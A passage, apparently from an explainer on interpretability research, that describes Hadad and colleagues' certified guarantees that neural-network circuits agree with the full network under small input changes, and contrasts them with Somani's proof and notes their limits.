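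They define a similar guarantee in which the patched values stay fixed and the input to both the circuit and the full network varies. They report that, in tests on standard vision models, their method certified circuits that still agree with the network when the input changes this way, while circuits found by sampling stopped agreeing after even tiny changes.

Unlike Somani's proof, these guarantees compare the circuit with the full network. But they cover only small regions around chosen inputs, and Hadad and colleagues haven't tested them on language models. They also certify a set of components without specifying what any of them computes. For an attention head, such a certificate could show that the rest of the network is unimportant within the region, but the query, key and value entries would still need separate tests.
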